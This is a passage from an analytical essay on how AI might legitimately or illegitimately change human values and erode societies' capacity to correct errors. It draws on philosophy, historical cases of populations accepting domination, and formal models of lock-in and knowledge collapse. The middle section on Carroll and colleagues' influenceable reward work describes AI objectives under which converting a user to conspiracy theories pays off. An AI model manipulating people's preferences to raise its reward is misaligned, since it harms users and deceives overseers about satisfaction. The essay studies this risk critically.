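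People could choose the method of reflection they prefer now, but that preference might be mistaken too. Or they could choose the method they would prefer after reflecting, which is circular. Almost any process can pass the test of whether people approve of it afterwards, since someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips may look back on the brainwashing as the moment he learned what matters. The island's schools would pass too. Carlsmith concludes that people can take advice from imagined wiser versions of themselves, but must still decide which of them to trust.

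This objection matters less when the mistake is simple. We don't need a complete theory of ideal reflection to say that Fred wants box B, or that an islander should know about the informers before deciding whether she loves her rulers.

### Judging how the change came about

Other philosophers look at how people came to hold their values. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. He also required that nothing had impaired her ability to reflect, and that she be minimally rational and not deceiving herself. Under these conditions, the islanders' gratitude means little if they have been afraid to express doubt since they were four. But every upbringing shapes how people reflect. Parents teach children to love their grandparents long before the children can weigh the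 reasons, and we don't usually think this makes the love any less their own.

Agnes Callard sets a more demanding standard in Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, a conversation with Hanson. She distinguishes value changes that happen to people from those they make themselves. A pill could change what someone believes, but that person would not be thinking through whether the belief is true. Callard thinks the equivalent of this thinking for values is aspiration, in which a person dimly senses that something is valuable and works to appreciate it more fully. For example, someone who suspects there is more to chess than they can yet see might join a club to find out.

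Hanson replied that people legitimately change their values in many other ways, such as spending time with people unlike themselves or noticing that a value has horrible consequences. Abolition supports his point. Some Britons worked hard to understand what slavery was like, but others must have signed petitions because their neighbours did. Aspiration alone also can't rule out the island, because a devout islander who thinks she loves her rulers too little might take extra lessons to appreciate them better. Callard could answer that aspiration should make people's values match what is truly valuable, but then we have to judge the rulers as well as the lessons.

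In her essay sequence *The Value Change Problem*, the AI alignment writer Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement matters because an AI that had blocked every attempt to change people's values in Britain in 1780 would have protected slavery.

Ammann borrows the idea of legitimacy from political philosophy, where it concerns procedures. Just as voters can legitimately elect a bad government, people can legitimately come to hold a bad value. She connects legitimacy with self-determination, people's ability to direct changes in their own values. The islanders had little of it, because they couldn't read the critics or leave the schools. But people can also use their self-determination to give it up. If a man freely joins a sect and vows never to read its critics, it is unclear whether the values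 he develops there are legitimate.

Carlsmith discusses another possible sign of a bad process, which is that it would have worked with any message. The island's schools could have taught children to love any ruler at all. By contrast, British abolitionists published a diagram of how traders packed people into a slave ship, which would have been of little use to anyone campaigning for slavery. This sign is helpful but not conclusive, because people grow attached to their home town almost regardless of what it is like, and some propaganda might work only because of what it says.

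Abolition took force as well as argument. A revolt by enslaved people in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 helped push Parliament to act, and the United States ended slavery only after a civil war. Anyone who judges changes of values by their process therefore has to accept that force can be legitimate when it frees people, or conclude that much of abolition was illegitimate. The distinction between ending a practice and changing minds helps here, because the law took away slaveholders' power over other people but left them free to argue that they had been right.

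### Whether the new values are true

These difficulties might all seem to disappear if morality is objective. Slavery would then be wrong whatever anyone thought about it, just as the earth was round even when people believed it was flat. Carlsmith describes a strong form of this view in *The despair of normative realism bot*, on which moral facts exist over and above anything science could discover about the natural world. The view fits many people's conviction that slavery would still have been wrong if slaveholders had managed to train everyone, including the people they enslaved, to approve of it.

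But nobody has an instrument for detecting moral facts. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that evolution had shaped our moral judgements because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they also matched an independent moral truth. Defenders of objective morality reply that evolution also shaped our ability to do mathematics, which most of us still trust. Even if they are right, the islanders are as certain that their rulers are good as we are that slavery is evil. To decide who is more likely to have found the truth, we would have to ask who had been free to examine the evidence and hear objections. Someone who believes in objective morality therefore still has to look at how people's values came about.

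### Why no simple instruction to an AI solves the problem

Companies that train AI to satisfy people face this problem in practice, because they have to choose whose satisfaction to measure. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) expressed it mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers usually describe an AI's task as a set of situations, the actions the AI can take, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and a fixed score for every step. Carroll and colleagues replaced the fixed score with a family of scores, one for each state of mind the person might be in. The AI's actions can change the person's state of mind as well as their situation.

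Carroll and colleagues give the example of an AI that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would score this −100 now, but +100 each time once he had become a conspiracy theorist. If the AI adds up the scores as Bob gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. The AI should never show him such material if judged by his present scores, but should always show it if judged by his later ones. Carroll and colleagues call this case normatively ambiguous because no plan is best by both sets of scores.

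They compared eight objectives that a developer might give the AI.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to change people early so that they are easier to please later |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in their starting values, or change them in the course of satisfying those values |
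| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve beyond that, and some unwanted influence remains |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their values develop | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's, for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan ahead |
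| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind, none of which may do worse than without the AI | Often only inaction qualifies |

The initial reward has the least obvious weakness. Carroll and colleagues adapted an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet even though it won't make him happy. An AI that follows his initial wishes encourages him to become one. He does and hates the life, but the AI keeps pushing him to continue because his earlier self wanted it.

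ParetoUD requires something close to unanimity, which protects Bob but allows too little. If we treat a slaveholding society as a person whose values might change, its original values have a veto, so an AI following this rule could not help to end slavery.

Carroll and colleagues argued that common methods already resemble some of the riskier objectives. Video recommenders often count clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

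The examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues were cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A good teacher, for example, changes what her pupils care about, and most of them are right to be grateful. But her pupils also have other teachers, whereas an AI company could apply one flawed rule to hundreds of millions of people.

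### Do outsiders have any right to judge future values?

Perhaps people today should not judge future values at all. The Britons of 1780 would have been wrong to bind us to their values, and our descendants may think the same of us. Hanson makes a related argument about AI in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He describes future AI systems with human-level abilities as "literally our descendants", because people are giving them human cultural traits such as humour, friendship, law and a love of liberty. He thinks we should let them adapt to their new worlds and choose what they become.

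In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* he adds that our human descendants were never going to share our values either. Cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. People might then live to see younger generations whose values are as foreign to them as those of a distant century. He had warned in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion* that faster change would lead older people to dislike the values of younger, more powerful people. He thinks it is inconsistent to accept such changes in humans but find them so alarming in AI.

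Hanson is right that we should not treat our own values as final. But part of his case for favouring AI descendants is that natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants. That doesn't show that we ought to do so, since natural selection has also favoured jealousy. Carlsmith finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible, though he thinks it identifies a real discomfort about trying to control the values of the future. If outsiders could never judge a society's values, we could not object to the island's rulers, or to a conqueror who drugged a population into contentment.

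We can fault a process without judging its result. Stuffing ballot boxes invalidates an election even if the better candidate wins, so an observer can object without knowing which candidate was better. Similarly, someone with no opinion of the island's rulers can object that they punished doubters and hid the evidence.

Hanson's later work comes close to this. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024) he worries that rapid changes in cultural norms are "not mostly driven by reason". According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he thinks there are now far fewer separate cultures, and less war and famine, so competition between cultures does less to remove harmful norms. He objects that such norms may be maladaptive rather than immoral, but he is still criticising how values change, and he doesn't assume that his own generation's values are correct.

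The reply still relies on some value judgements. An islander who thinks obedience is the highest virtue may see nothing wrong with punishing doubt. But the reply requires much less agreement. People who disagree about religion, politics and the future of AI can still agree that everyone should be able to find out where their values came from and reconsider them.

### Three routes to the same result

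Consider again a country where acceptance of AI judges rises from 30% to 70% in ten years. This could happen in at least three ways. AI assistants might persuade people with sound arguments, giving evidence that AI judges make fewer mistakes and answering objections. Or people might come to depend on an assistant for work and companionship, and approve of AI judges because the same company supplies them and they are afraid of it losing business. Or the courts might hand over parking fines, then small claims and finally criminal trials, and people might gradually get used to it without anyone having set out to change their minds. The table shows what each standard would probably imply.

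| Standard | Sound arguments | Dependence | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Against the result, perhaps in favour of the method | Against | Against |
| Approval afterwards | In favour | In favour | In favour |
| Ideal reflection | Probably in favour | Probably against | Unclear |
| Quality of the process | In favour, if people also heard the other side | Against | Disputed |
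| Moral truth | Depends on whether AI judges are right | Depends on whether AI judges are right | Depends on whether AI judges are right |

A change of values seems easiest to accept when sound arguments cause it, since people who oppose AI judges today may still want to change their minds if the evidence is good. But there can be sound arguments on both sides. In Anthropic's trial, an honest case for either side persuaded most of the analysts. If an equally honest assistant could have persuaded the country to reject AI judges, whoever decided which side the assistant argued also decided the country's values. People would need to hear the best arguments against AI judges, preferably from a source the company did not train.

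People who depend on an AI assistant might support AI judges only because they fear losing the assistant. To test this, a researcher could give some of them an equally good assistant from another company and ask them about AI judges again six months later. If far fewer of them supported AI judges, their earlier support probably came from that fear. The researcher could run this test without deciding whether AI judges are a good idea. People with poor eyesight depend on glasses and are right to value them, so dependence alone is not a problem. It becomes one when it leads people to approve of something else that they would otherwise reject.

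Slow drift is the hardest case. People's values change without anyone deceiving them or ignoring their objections, but also without anyone giving them reasons. Carroll and colleagues' comparison with how values would have developed without AI is little help, because after decades of daily AI use nobody could say how that would have happened.

Drift also played a part in the success of abolition. Most Britons today inherited their opposition to slavery and never had to be persuaded of it. But any of them can read what enslaved people wrote about their lives, compare it with slaveholders' defences of slavery, and see which is more credible. A country that had drifted into accepting AI judges could make a similar comparison if it still had some human courts or could study another country's. If the last human judges had retired and nobody remembered why people had once wanted them, the country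 would have nothing to compare the AI judges with.

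## Have populations come to accept their own domination before?

Writers have claimed since at least the sixteenth century that real populations come to accept their rulers, much like the imaginary islanders who learned to love theirs. The claim is hard to check because someone who sincerely accepts a ruler may behave exactly like someone who fears him.

### Why people might accept it

In the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, probably written around 1550, the young Frenchman Étienne de La Boétie asked how one man, often a feeble one, could rule millions. He argued that a tyrant has only the eyes, hands and soldiers that his subjects lend him, so they could bring him down by refusing to serve. La Boétie thought they went on serving mainly out of habit, since people born under a tyrant take their condition for natural. He added that rulers kept their subjects amused, and repeated an ancient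 story that King Cyrus of Persia pacified the city of Sardis by opening taverns, brothels and public games there instead of leaving a garrison. A tyrant also had half a dozen favourites, who had hundreds of followers, who had thousands more beneath them. All of these people profited from the tyranny and stood to lose if he fell, though they may never have accepted it as right.

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville warned of a gentler kind of rule, in which a government looks after its citizens so thoroughly that they lose the habit of running their own lives. It would provide for their needs, manage their affairs and keep them in permanent childhood. They would still vote, and would console themselves that they had chosen their own guardians. Tocqueville was predicting a danger, so his account is not evidence that any population has ended up this way.

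The political theorist Steven Lukes gave a more general account of power in 1974. If a factory's smoke makes a town ill, for example, its owner can win the council's vote on a smoke law, or keep the subject off the council's agenda. Lukes added a third dimension of power, in which the owner shapes what residents want. If they come to see the smoke as a sign of jobs, nobody asks for a law. Critics replied that an observer can't easily know what residents would otherwise have wanted.

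In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described how people might adjust their wishes to what they are allowed or able to have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called the results adaptive preferences and distinguished them from the preferences of someone who deliberately trains herself to want less. The economist Amartya Sen cited a possible example from a 1944 survey near Calcutta, in which 48.5% of widowers said their health was poor or indifferent but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were generally worse off. The widows may have learned to expect little, or they may have thought it wrong to complain to a stranger.

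The psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994 that people are motivated to see existing arrangements as fair, even when those arrangements disadvantage them, and called this system justification. In a later experiment by Jost, women at Yale suggested lower pay for their own writing than men did for theirs, although independent judges rated the work equally good. But the theory's boldest prediction, that disadvantaged people will sometimes defend a system more strongly than those who benefit from it, has not held up well. Mark Brandt tested it in 2013 with surveys covering several decades and dozens of countries, and found that disadvantaged groups generally didn't trust their institutions more than other people did.

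### Roman Britain

The Roman historian Tacitus wrote a biography of his father-in-law, Agricola, who governed Britain from about AD 77 to 84. According to Tacitus, Agricola wanted to accustom a warlike people to peace and comfort. He helped them build temples, public squares and houses, and had the sons of chiefs educated. Britons began to wear togas and enjoy baths and elegant dinners. Tacitus wrote that in their ignorance they called this civilisation, when it was part of their slavery.

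No Briton's account survives, and Tacitus was mostly describing the leading families. Archaeologists have found that many country people went on living in roundhouses for generations. Less than twenty years before Agricola arrived, rebels led by Boudica had burned London and Colchester, so the Britons had recent reasons to fear Rome as well as to admire it. A chief who learned Latin could also gain office and protection. Roman rule ended in about 410, when an empire in crisis could no longer defend the province. Most of the towns and villas decayed within decades, but the trade and coinage that had paid for them had also disappeared, so we can infer little from their decay about whether people had valued them.

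### An Appalachian mining valley

In the early 1970s John Gaventa began studying a poor valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. According to *Extending Gaventa*, a conference paper about his work, a single multinational corporation held most of the valley's land and coal. He had expected such inequality to produce a revolt and wanted to know why he saw so little sign of one. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) recalled concluding that, over several generations, corporate control of the land had kept some complaints and some people out of politics. At the extreme, residents came to accept an unjust situation and even to defend it. He based this conclusion on the valley's history because residents' statements that they were content would not have settled the matter.

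The silence did not last. Over the next forty years, people in the region built two large community organisations that fought destructive mining and unequal taxes. Both grew out of activists' research into who owned the land. Other residents set up land trusts and radio stations, or blocked mining with sit-ins. But the valley is still poor, and outsiders still own its minerals. Many homes in the surrounding counties once displayed pictures of Franklin Roosevelt and John Kennedy, but in 2016 about 80% of voters there chose Donald Trump. Some commentators took this as proof that the region had embraced authoritarian politics. Gaventa objected that they looked only at presidential elections and so missed the local resistance.

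### Nazi schooling

There are better measurements of the effects of deliberate indoctrination. Nazi Germany taught racial hatred throughout the school curriculum and made membership of the Hitler Youth compulsory. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to see how much of this teaching had lasted. The sample covered 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents, in 264 towns and cities.

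The surveys asked seven questions about Jews, with answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Voigtländer and Voth counted people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions, such as whether Jews had too much influence in the world. About 4% of the whole sample met this standard. Among people born in the 1930s, about 10% did, more than double the share among those born in the decades before and after.

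People born in the 1920s had grown up under the Nazis too, and their average views were also more hostile. But the men among them were no more likely than other Germans to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war.

Nazi indoctrination had more effect where people were already prejudiced. The increase in committed antisemitism among people born in the 1930s was larger in towns where antisemitic parties had done well in elections between 1890 and 1912. The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members in a town made no detectable difference, so Voigtländer and Voth concluded that schools and youth organisations had probably mattered most. But these were much the same everywhere, so the researchers could not compare children who had Nazi schooling with children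 who did not. People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger when they were young, which may have affected their views.

Germany's enemies ended Nazi rule by force, and later generations went to different schools. The surveys took place more than fifty years after Nazi rule ended, when nobody had anything to gain by professing Nazi beliefs, so the antisemitic answers were probably sincere, and some people will have hidden such views. But about nine in ten of the most affected generation did not count as committed antisemites. We can't tell whether this majority had abandoned what they learned or never believed it.

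### East Germany after reunification

The division of Germany from 1945 to 1990 is a natural experiment in how a political system affects people, because it had nothing to do with differences between East and West Germans. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared the two groups' answers from 1997 and 2002 about who should provide financial security for people who were old, ill or unemployed. East Germans wanted more from government than West Germans did, even after decades under an intrusive state. In 1997 they were 15–18 percentage points more likely to give the state most or all of the responsibility, after allowing for income and other differences.

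The gap was widest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. East Germans were also more likely to think that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out, as communist teaching held. Some of the gap may have come from migration. About three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control had more reason to go. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln thought this effect was too small to explain the whole gap, partly because most migrants seem to have left for their families or for better living standards.

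They estimated that East and West Germans would hold almost the same views within 20 to 40 years. About a third of the change would come from old people dying and young people growing up, and the rest from individuals changing their minds. This estimate was too optimistic, since by 2017 the gap had barely narrowed further on four of the five questions, and young people born to East German parents after reunification still wanted more from the state. Other differences have faded faster. Gallup reports that the average gap between East and West across 53 measures of opinion has fallen from 4.9 percentage points in 2008–2010 to 2.2.

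Wanting generous pensions is not the same as accepting domination, and many West Germans want them too. But the German case shows that people can get rid of a government and still keep some of the attitudes they formed under it.

### Beijing students and uncensored news

Censorship could also work by leaving people uninterested in what they are missing. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some students 18 months of free access to software that let them visit foreign websites blocked by the Chinese government, and recorded which sites those students visited.

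Nearly half the students who received the software never used it. Of those who did, almost none spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Price had not been the main obstacle, because similar tools cost at most about $25 a month and some were free.

The researchers also gave some of the students small incentives to visit Western news sites for four months. These students kept reading after the incentives ended and came to trust the sites more. At the end of the experiment, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang concluded that the students had underestimated how valuable the news would be, and that fear of punishment was unlikely to have kept them away.

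Reading the news changed what the students thought. They were 42% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. They also became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. On a combined ranking of these outcomes, the typical student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. More students planned to study abroad, but they were no more likely to protest.

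The news did not spread far. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that this was too little to inform the whole student population, even if many more students got free access, but that giving every student the incentives as well would have been enough. The experiment involved young, well-educated people in one city, and the censorship continues, so nobody knows what would happen if such a programme reached millions.

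### Obedience without consent

The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott thought that scholars had greatly exaggerated how often people accept their own subordination. He spent about two years in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s, when rich farmers had begun using combine harvesters that took work away from the poor. Poor villagers were polite to the rich in public but mocked them in private, and some stole rice or worked slowly. A visitor who saw only the politeness would have thought the poor were resigned to their position.

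In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott called what people say in front of the powerful the public transcript, and what they say behind their backs the hidden transcript. Rulers and researchers mostly hear the public transcript. Scott criticised Gaventa on these grounds and reversed his question, asking why subordinate people so often overestimate their chances of winning. According to Scott, history gives them little reason to expect that they will win, yet they have often rebelled as though they could.

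Scott also distinguished the belief that rulers deserve to rule from the belief that nothing can be done about it, which others had confused. He thought the first was rare, and that even people who held the second often imagined the world turned upside down, with the rich serving the poor.

Gaventa called this one of the most useful criticisms of his book. He accepted that asking why people are quiet can lead researchers to overlook resistance. But he added that asking only why they resist can make small acts seem more important than they are; stealing a sack of rice, for example, does not stop the harvesters.

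Scott's objection is most convincing where people know who is harming them. The Malaysian villagers could see the machine that had replaced them and complain about it at home. The Beijing students were silent about some events because they had never heard of them, not because they were hiding their opinions.

### Why revolutions come as a surprise

When people publicly express a view they don't privately hold because of social or political pressure, they can mislead everyone at once. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and used it in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why so few people foresee revolutions. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed.

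In Kuran's model, people choose whether to support the government or the opposition in public. They gain more approval by supporting the side with more supporters, but they dislike betraying their own opinion. Let *x* be how far a woman privately prefers the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of people she expects to support it publicly. If approval and honesty matter equally to her and both increase linearly, supporting the opposition is worth *S* + *x* and supporting the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). She will join the opposition once *S* + *x* reaches 1.

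Suppose ten people have private scores of 1, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first protests alone, so *S* is 0.1. The second stays at home because she would join only if *S* were at least 0.15. The government seems to have 90% support. Then the price of bread goes up, and the second person's score rises from 0.85 to 0.9. She joins, which raises *S* to 0.2, so the third person joins too, and so on until all ten are protesting. The group's average private opinion has moved by only 0.005. Four of the ten still prefer the old government but now hide that preference from the new one.

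In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989. When a poll early the next year included a question he had requested, about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. In May 1989, East German officials claimed that almost 99% of voters supported the approved candidates in local elections. The communists' successor party won about 16% of the vote in the election of 18 March 1990, in which Gieseke (2015) says a "silent majority" gave a clear verdict.

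Kuran's theory explains sudden collapses well but makes it hard to predict where one will happen. A society where everyone is pretending can look identical to one where everyone is sincere until something goes wrong. Kuran also thought that pretence could become belief. If nobody voices an objection in public for long enough, younger people never hear it, and their private opinions change too.

### How to tell acceptance from silence

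The obvious way to find out whether people sincerely support their ruler is to let them answer in secret. Free elections do this, and researchers can sometimes do it in an unfree country with a list experiment. They show one group three statements and ask only how many are true for them. A second group sees the same three plus "I support the president". If the first group's average answer is 1.5 and the second's is 2.3, the difference of 0.8 means that about 80% support him. Nobody has had to reveal their own view. Timothy Frye and colleagues ran this experiment in Russia in early 2015 and estimated that around 80% of people supported Vladimir Putin, within about ten points of what people said when asked directly. Most of his support at the time therefore seems to have been sincere, if people trusted the method.

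To judge whether people have accepted their position, researchers can also watch what they do when they think it is safe. The poor villagers who mocked the rich in private had not accepted theirs, and neither had many of the East Germans who left for the West while they could.

Another test is whether support lasts once the pressure ends. Pretended support should disappear within weeks, as it did in East Germany in 1989, while sincere attitudes should persist. East Germans still held their views on the welfare state in 1997, when no secret police were enforcing them. A population can therefore hide what it thinks of its rulers while sincerely believing some of what they taught. People still living under the regime cannot use this test.

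None of these methods would have found anything wrong with the Beijing students before the experiment. The students might have truthfully told an interviewer that they weren't interested in foreign news. Chen and Yang discovered otherwise by giving them the chance to try it and seeing whether they continued by choice. The same approach would help with adaptive preferences, since people who dismiss something they can't have might like it if they could get it.

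### Which checks could AI remove?

La Boétie's advice to stop serving works only while a ruler needs people's service. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep shooting at crowds, and in late 1978, striking oil workers cut off much of the Shah's income. Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI could take over such work, so this check on rulers might disappear. Its loss would also weaken the mechanism Kuran described, because revolutions of that kind succeed only if power depends on public support. Without that dependence, all ten people could stop pretending on the same day and achieve nothing. That is still some way off, since AI depends on people to build and repair its data centres and power stations.

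Other societies helped end or limit most of these cases. The Allies defeated the Nazis, most East Germans could watch West German television, and the Beijing students could read foreign newspapers. AI would remove this check only if nearly every country came to depend on systems that made the same mistakes. Rival governments have good reasons to expose each other's failures, so this is the check most likely to survive.

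A new generation offers less protection against lasting acceptance of domination than it might seem to. Young Germans after 1945 grew up with different views partly because they had different teachers, but many children of East Germans learned their parents' attitudes at home. AI could weaken that protection further if the same system taught grandparents and grandchildren, or if each new model learned from the last. But companies now replace their models far more often than schools replace their teachers. Even GPT-4o, which users campaigned to keep, lasted less than two years in ChatGPT. For AI to pass on one doctrine for generations, something would have to keep that doctrine constant through dozens of new versions.

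Another check Scott named is having somewhere to talk freely. He thought subordinates might truly come to believe in their own subordination if their rulers isolated them from each other and watched them constantly, but he considered these conditions very rare outside places such as prisons. Someone who shares her doubts only with an AI assistant is in a slightly similar position. A company or government might be able to read what she writes, and her neighbours never learn that she agrees with them. Most people still have friends to talk to, so this would become a serious problem only if assistants largely replaced those friends.

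The comparison may also exaggerate the danger. Nazi and communist leaders knew what they wanted people to believe, and controlled the schools for years. If AI changes people's judgement through ordinary commercial incentives, nobody would be teaching a doctrine, and the outcome would be closer to Tocqueville's prediction than to any of the historical cases. Nazi schooling also worked best when it built on old prejudices, and no society has a comparable tradition of deference to AI.

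The Beijing experiment is the closest parallel to a loss of recognition. Critics of AI could be free to publish their evidence and still have few readers, because people satisfied with their assistants' answers would see no reason to look for it. The students changed their habits after four months of small rewards, but the researchers who paid them had read the foreign press and knew what the students were missing.

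## What would make the loss impossible to reverse?

A decline in judgement becomes a point of no return only when people have lost the capacity they would need to repair it. Short of that, they often recover. Doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years, but largely gave it up in the nineteenth century, after some of them started counting how many patients died. They had been wrong about the treatment, but they could still keep records, compare them and publish the result. If they had lost that ability too, they might still be bleeding patients today.

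### A simple model of repair

A small model can make this more exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers and no data behind it. Let *C* be a society's capacity to correct its errors, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and suppose it changes over time according to

d*C*/d*t* = *rC*(1 − *C*) − *e*

The first term is repair. People rebuild this capacity by using what they still have, as when experienced reporters train new ones, so repair is slow when *C* is close to 0. It is also slow when *C* is close to 1, because little needs rebuilding. The second term, *e*, is erosion, the capacity society loses each year, for instance because people let AI do their checking.

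If *r* is 0.4 and *e* is 0.05, repair equals erosion at two levels of capacity, about 0.85 and about 0.15. The upper level is stable. If capacity drops to 0.7, repair adds 0.084 a year, more than the 0.05 that erosion removes, so capacity climbs back to 0.85. The lower level is a tipping level. If capacity drops to 0.1, repair adds only 0.036 a year, so capacity falls to zero.

Repair is fastest at *C* = 0.5, where it adds 0.1 a year. If erosion rises above 0.1, it exceeds repair at every level of *C*, so no stable level remains. People may still have plenty of time to reverse the decline. Suppose erosion jumps to 0.12 in a society that starts at 0.85. Its capacity falls to 0.5 after about 11 years and to 0.15 after about 22. The society recovers if people bring erosion back down to 0.05 before capacity reaches 0.15.

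But suppose people need a capacity of at least 0.5 to see the problem and lower erosion. They then have 11 years to act instead of 22. After that, lowering erosion would still allow a full recovery, but nobody would be able to lower it. The point of no return has moved up from 0.15 to 0.5. People may feel reassured as they pass it, because the decline is slowest there, at 0.02 a year compared with 0.07 at the start.

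The result depends on the assumption that repairing judgement takes judgement. If repair were *r*(1 − *C*), so that it didn't require existing capacity, there would be no tipping level. Capacity would settle at 0.7 under the higher erosion and recover to about 0.88 whenever erosion eased. An outsider who could see the problem and lower erosion would also remove the point of no return at 0.5.

### Models that learn from the people they teach

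People and AI models could also sustain a false belief by learning from each other, in the loop mentioned earlier. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues worked out when this would happen. In their model, a group of people estimate a quantity, such as how often a medicine causes a rash. In every round, each person makes a new measurement and consults a single AI, which has combined everyone's latest beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own views, so they count the same evidence twice.

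Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Each time evidence passes from a person to the AI and back to the whole group, its total weight is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the evidence loses weight with each pass, and people eventually find the truth. If it is above 1, the weight grows, and chance errors in the earliest measurements outweigh everything people measure later. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 if both weights exceed 0.1. In all 15 simulations that Qiu and colleagues ran with a product of 1.1, the group became convinced of a wrong value.

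"Wrong" here means anything other than exactly right, so the error may be too small to matter. The people in the model also never discover that the AI is repeating their own views and never come to trust it less. Qiu and colleagues pointed out that fact-checking and knowledge that AI gains from sources other than people would work against lock-in, but they left open whether these would be enough to prevent it.

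In one experiment, researchers had 100 AI agents debate four political and social questions taken from Reddit. The agents repeatedly consulted another AI that summarised the group's views, and on every question they converged near one end of the range of opinion. However, the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the summary, and they used the same small model for the agents and the summariser.

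To look for evidence of the loop in people, Qiu and colleagues studied about 838,000 conversations from a public site that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when the site switches to a version trained on newer human data. Their main measure showed this at all three switches they could study, although some other measures gave unclear results. Over the whole year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. In an analysis of the most active users, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

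Qiu and colleagues called this early evidence because something else could have changed on the same dates. The messages also show only what people wrote about, and someone who asks about fewer political ideas has not necessarily come to believe anything false. Nobody tested whether these users would change their minds if they saw contrary evidence.

### Knowledge that nobody renews

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a loop that works through effort instead of belief. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how infections spread, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case gains both, and her colleagues can use the general knowledge. But she makes the effort for her patient's sake, without considering the benefit to others. If AI tells her what is wrong with the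 patient, she has less reason to make that effort, and if she doesn't, her colleagues learn nothing from the case.

General knowledge also goes out of date, because new diseases and new treatments appear. Let *X* be the precision of what society knows, which is 1 divided by the variance of its best estimate. In the model,

1/*X*(next period) = 1/(*X* + new knowledge) + drift

If *X* is 4, people add 1 each period and the drift is 0.05, then *X* stays at 4. If people add only 0.5, *X* falls to about 3.7. People then have even less reason to make an effort, because information about a patient is less useful to a doctor who knows less medicine, so they add even less the next period.

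Whether this ends in collapse depends on how much people cut their effort when learning becomes less rewarding. If a 1% fall in the reward makes them cut it by less than 4%, society's general knowledge settles at a single positive level, which falls as AI becomes more accurate. If they cut it by more than 4%, the model behaves much like the invented one above, with a stable high level and a tipping level below which knowledge falls to zero. More accurate AI brings these two levels closer together until, beyond a certain accuracy, both disappear and society loses its general knowledge however much it starts with.

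Acemoglu and colleagues said their analysis was purely theoretical, and the working paper had not been peer reviewed. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, pointed out that nobody has measured the reaction the result depends on. The best evidence they found comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public. The number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Programmers may be solving fewer new problems, or solving them in private chats. People could also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn.

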